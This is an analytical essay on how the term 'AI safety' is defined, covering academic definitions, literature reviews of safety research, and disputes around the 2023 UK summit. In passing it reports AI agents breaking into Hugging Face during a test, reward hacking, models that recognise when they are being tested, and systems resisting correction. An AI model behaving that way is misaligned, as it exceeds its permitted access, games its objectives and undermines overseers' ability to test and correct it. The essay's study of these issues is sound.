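Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is close to ISO/IEC's definition with AI added. Habli also gives a positive version, which replaces "freedom" with "protection". The positive version is more useful just before a release, because a chatbot that nobody has opened yet is free from the risk of giving bad advice but may have no protection against it.

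Habli takes "use" to cover the AI system's surroundings as well as the algorithm, including other software, hardware, the people who rely on the system, and even a shortage of staff that makes a hospital depend on it too much. "Harm" covers discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy as well as injury. Habli wants the concept to be broad enough for everyone to contribute, but also wants to keep the specialist methods engineers already use for physical and psychological harm.

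But the word "use" could exclude harm caused during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. Habli traces the causes of harm back as far as data collection, so he would probably count the break-in, but a company's lawyer could argue that a test is not use. Writing "development or use" would make clear that tests are included.

Official definitions are narrower in different ways. The 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, describes a safe AI system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. It lists privacy and fairness separately, as other qualities of trustworthy AI. A biased hiring filter can therefore be safe in NIST's sense and still be untrustworthy. The definition is also hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot if nobody has defined those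 conditions.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* covers malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society such as lost jobs, but only for general-purpose AI, which excludes a network that only reads road signs. Lin and colleagues wrote that the previous edition treated safety as managing the full range of risks from advanced AI. They suggest that fear of rare but extreme disasters helped give "safety" this broad meaning.

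*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, defines safety as "the absence of harm to people or the environment". No widely used product could meet that definition if it were taken literally. The proceedings add that each sector needs its own threshold for acceptable risk, which makes the definition workable but also brings it close to Habli's.

### Three definitions of the field

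The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, compare three ways to define the field:

- The "Safety Conception" includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI.
- The "Catastrophic Conception" includes only, or mainly, research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The "Engineering Conception" includes research that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI, such as identifying hazards and estimating risks.

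They sort research projects differently:

| Project | Any harm | Catastrophic risk | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a sign reader work in fog | included | only if the lessons apply to dangerous future systems | included |
| Measuring bias in a hiring filter | included | excluded or marginal | included if the methods are those of engineering |
| Arguing that very capable AI would seek power | included | included | excluded |
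| Asking whether a government may legitimately let AI decide benefit claims | excluded unless the aim is to reduce harm | excluded | excluded |

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the catastrophic view to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the existential risk from AI with general, human-like abilities. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's founding documents, turned such concerns into five technical problems, including harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote the paper in support of the broad view, because it describes its subject as harmful behaviour from the poor design of real-world systems.

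### The concept people state and the one they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the "manifest" concept people believe they are using from the "operative" concept that determines how they apply a word. If a club says it is open to everybody but admits only engineers, its manifest rule is "anyone" and its operative rule is "engineers".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the manifest concept of AI safety, the one people take themselves to be using, is often broad. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is AI Safety?* is a typical example, covering accidents, misuse and loss of control. In practice, they argue, researchers often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal or as belonging to another field.

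Much of their evidence consists of mission statements and introductions to papers. For instance, they quote a 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks". Such statements show what people say the field is about, so they are better evidence of a second manifest concept than of an operative one. Records of which projects funders rejected, or whom companies hired for their safety teams, would be more direct evidence of an operative concept.

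Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety people should use, and apply two tests. The concept should explain why the field's typical research projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm from AI.

On the first test, they argue that the catastrophic definition leaves out too much. Research on resisting attacks, interpreting networks and training models on human preferences mostly uses existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model may produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training text contained both. The engineering definition leaves out proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power. A definition broader than theirs would include research that has nothing to do with harm and leave the field with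 no common aim.

For the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds whatever it expects to reduce harm most, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first can choose any project open to the other two, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect it to prevent more harm. They also think restricting the subject matter leads to gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that already believed in future catastrophe would be likely to present its result as safety research.

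### Does the broad definition work?

The broad definition excludes some research on the ethics of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention research on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on helping people to flourish. Suppose a city lets an AI system assign school places, and every family does at least as well as before. Parents may still object that nobody elected the system or that they cannot challenge its decisions. Their complaint is about legitimacy, and it would remain even if engineers eliminated the risk of harm.

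This is a sensible limit, but it depends on what counts as harm. Anyone who considers losing a say in public decisions a harm can bring the complaint back into AI safety. The definition is therefore open to the same disputes about baselines and defaults that arise when nobody is physically hurt. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that safety research, as they define it, mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and measurable, so research that questions these assumptions often falls outside the field.

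The definition also gives funders little guidance, because applicants can claim that almost any project reduces some harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that funders should compare projects on merit. But they give their first imaginary community an unfair advantage by assuming it can tell which projects have the most merit.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A funder can pay for only one of two projects. One would prevent 100 deaths a year from bad medical advice, and the funder could verify the result. The other would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one in 100,000 a year:

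*100,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000 expected deaths prevented a year*

If the funder trusts both figures, it should choose the second project. But the estimate for the catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000. A cautious funder may always choose the project it can verify. Compared with that policy, reserving some money for catastrophes would prevent more deaths if the estimate is about right or too low, but fewer if the true figure is 10.

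Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They use this to argue against the catastrophic definition. It is also a reason to protect research on future systems from direct comparison with work on existing systems, but a funder can do that by setting aside a budget, without claiming that the rest of the research is not about safety.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

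The most obvious reason to define AI safety as preventing catastrophes is that they are so severe. A field that gives equal attention to extinction and rude chatbots has its priorities wrong, even if rude chatbots are far more common. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broadly defined field would still put work on catastrophes first if that work had more merit than other safety work, though they suspect it doesn't.

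Irreversibility is a better reason. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh answers people who doubt that today's remedies will work on superintelligent AI by pointing out that safety engineering has always advanced in small steps. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into strict rules over decades of learning from failures. That method works only if people survive the failures. If we could not recover from the first serious loss of control over an AI, researchers have to learn from smaller incidents and from theory. The break-in at Hugging Face is one such incident, which suggests that work on present and future systems should stay closely connected.

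Another argument is that catastrophic risk needs different methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that existing management standards were meant for narrow AI, and that the most capable models bring "qualitatively novel challenges" as well as making old risks worse. For example, a test designed for a valve is no use on a model that can recognise when it is being tested. But the paper also warns that new practices at AI companies often conflict with established risk management and may undermine it. Different methods are a reason for specialists to have their own training and tools, but they can have these within one field, as surgeons and epidemiologists do in medicine.

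Supporters can also argue that catastrophic risk is neglected. A company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to stop it insulting customers, but weaker reasons to study a disaster that may never happen or that would mostly hurt people who aren't its customers. This argument depends on where money and attention go, and critics of the catastrophic definition think other harms are the neglected ones.

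### Whose terms?

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) worried that governments and companies were setting priorities around a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models, and big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from current products. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, argued that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

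Their example of the cuts shows why the definition matters. If a company counts only future catastrophes as safety, it can claim to spend more on safety while doing less about the harm its products cause now. However, the argument for a sociotechnical approach is compatible with studying catastrophes. Whether a dangerous model gets released depends on managers, investors and regulators, so even a researcher who cares only about extinction has good reason to study institutions. Lazar and Nelson object to treating safety as a purely technical problem, and their objection applies equally to a purely technical approach to bias.

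Researchers from both sides have since tried to work together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI.

### What safety researchers publish

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked whether published AI safety research matches the view that the field is about catastrophic risk. They searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,783 papers.

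They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one very specific use. That left 383, which they sorted by the risk each addressed. From most to least common, the risks were:

1. noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data
2. lack of monitoring, including networks that nobody can interpret
3. badly specified systems
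4. lack of control, including goals that conflict with what people want
5. unsafe exploration, where a system tries dangerous actions while learning
6. attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a system that resists correction

The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Kasirzadeh adds that about two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a specific remedy. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older work on the safety of technology, and that people should not equate it with existential risk.

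Their method partly determined this result. The search term "robust" brings in many papers about classifiers that cope with messy data, which is reliability work in the engineering sense. The databases also leave out most preprints and the online forums where people discuss extinction most. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge both omissions. A paper on conflicting goals may also be relevant to catastrophic risk without mentioning it, so the small last group understates how much of the research is relevant. The review is good evidence that a lot of ordinary technical work is done under the name of safety, but weak evidence about what most safety researchers care about. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is neglected could cite the review in support.

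A larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), compared 1,780 safety papers, many of them from AI companies and research institutes, with 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics. The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic content, and the safety papers with badly specified systems. Some topics appeared almost entirely in one group, such as people's inability to challenge an automated decision in the ethics papers and AI that improves itself in the safety papers.

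But the safety and ethics papers both studied opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. In a computer comparison of titles and abstracts, the two groups also became more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers. Part of that trend may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. The study had to sort papers into "safety" and "ethics" by where they came from before comparing them, so it cannot show where the border between the fields should be.

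Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two communities work on shared problems while stating their disagreements openly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini go further and want shared conferences and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams at AI companies. The more modest proposal has the advantage that two researchers can fix a faulty benchmark together without agreeing on what AI safety is.

### One summit, opposite complaints

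Critics of the British AI Safety Summit in 2023 disagreed about whether it had used "safety" too broadly or too narrowly. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), John Tasioulas objected that the summit had stretched the term to cover values such as human rights and the UN's development goals. His colleague Brent Mittelstadt complained there that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism, and so ignored a decade of research on existing harms.

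Both had a point, because the declaration was broad and the agenda narrow. Tasioulas was also less hostile to the broad wording than the famous phrase suggests. He hoped it was an admission that talk of existential risk had been too restrictive, and he thought "safety" might have served as a neutral term that factions could agree on. The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* makes the same point about the declaration's signatories, 27 countries and the European Union, but asks how anyone will interpret and rank the values the declaration lists.

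A broad word helps people start negotiating, but it leaves them the hardest part of the work. It can also hide conflicts between values. *Safe AI and moral AI* imagines a dishonest, abusive chatbot that is safe but not moral, because only a few researchers can talk to it and it doesn't bother them. It also imagines an AI that follows a moral theory perfectly and sacrifices many human test subjects for the greater good, which makes it moral by that theory's standards but not safe. If "safe" means "good in every way", people can't use the word to distinguish safety from morality in either case.

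A narrow definition creates a different problem, because it limits who is invited to the discussion. If a summit on AI safety covers only weapons and loss of control, an expert on hiring discrimination has no obvious place there. At the time of the 2023 UK summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris tried to avoid this by calling for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, observes that even this speech kept policy firmly tied to "safe AI". People concerned about who owns and controls AI would still have had to present that concern as a safety problem.

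### Doing without the bare word

Another option is to always state what a system is safe from, for whom, in what use, and by whose judgement, rather than using "safe" on its own. This extends ISO/IEC's advice to write "slip resistant" instead of "safe". It also fits the account by Habli, who asks to whom a risk is unacceptable and "given what else", meaning the benefits and other risks people have to weigh against it.

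Developers publish their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The kind of result that appears there can be judged from OpenAI's 91% score in 2025 for its model's replies about suicide and self-harm. The four questions have these answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Safe from what? | undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm |
| For whom? | users who write about these subjects |
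| In what use? | more than 1,000 test conversations, chosen because they were difficult |
| By whose judgement? | OpenAI's, with clinicians who agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time |

A careful claim would be that 91% of the model's replies in a difficult test met OpenAI's own standard. Under the catastrophic definition, this result has little to do with AI safety. An engineer might call it a measure of reliability until somebody works out how often a bad reply leads to harm. Under the broad definition, it is plainly safety research. People holding any of these three views could accept the claim and see that it leaves open how many bad replies are tolerable.

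Stating the four answers doesn't settle every dispute. People who say "preventing extinction" and "preventing discrimination" instead of "safety" may still disagree about which deserves more money. But they will be arguing about priorities rather than about which goal should be called "safety", and evidence and values can help to decide priorities.

The more serious problem is that a developer can choose convenient answers. It could publish 20 precise, true claims about 20 harms and leave out the one that matters most. Somebody also has to make a single decision about whether to release the model, and a list of separate results isn't enough to settle it. A safety case can deal with part of this if it also lists the harms the developer considered but did not test for, with reasons. Outside reviewers can then look for harms missing from both lists.

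Institutes, laws and conferences will still need short names, and "AI safety" is probably too well established to replace. The broad definition suits such a name because it excludes no type of harm in advance. An institute can then publish a narrower remit, as Britain's did when it excluded bias, so that everyone can see which harms it leaves to others. Habli's definition is the best candidate for judging a particular system, provided that whoever uses it also gives the four answers.
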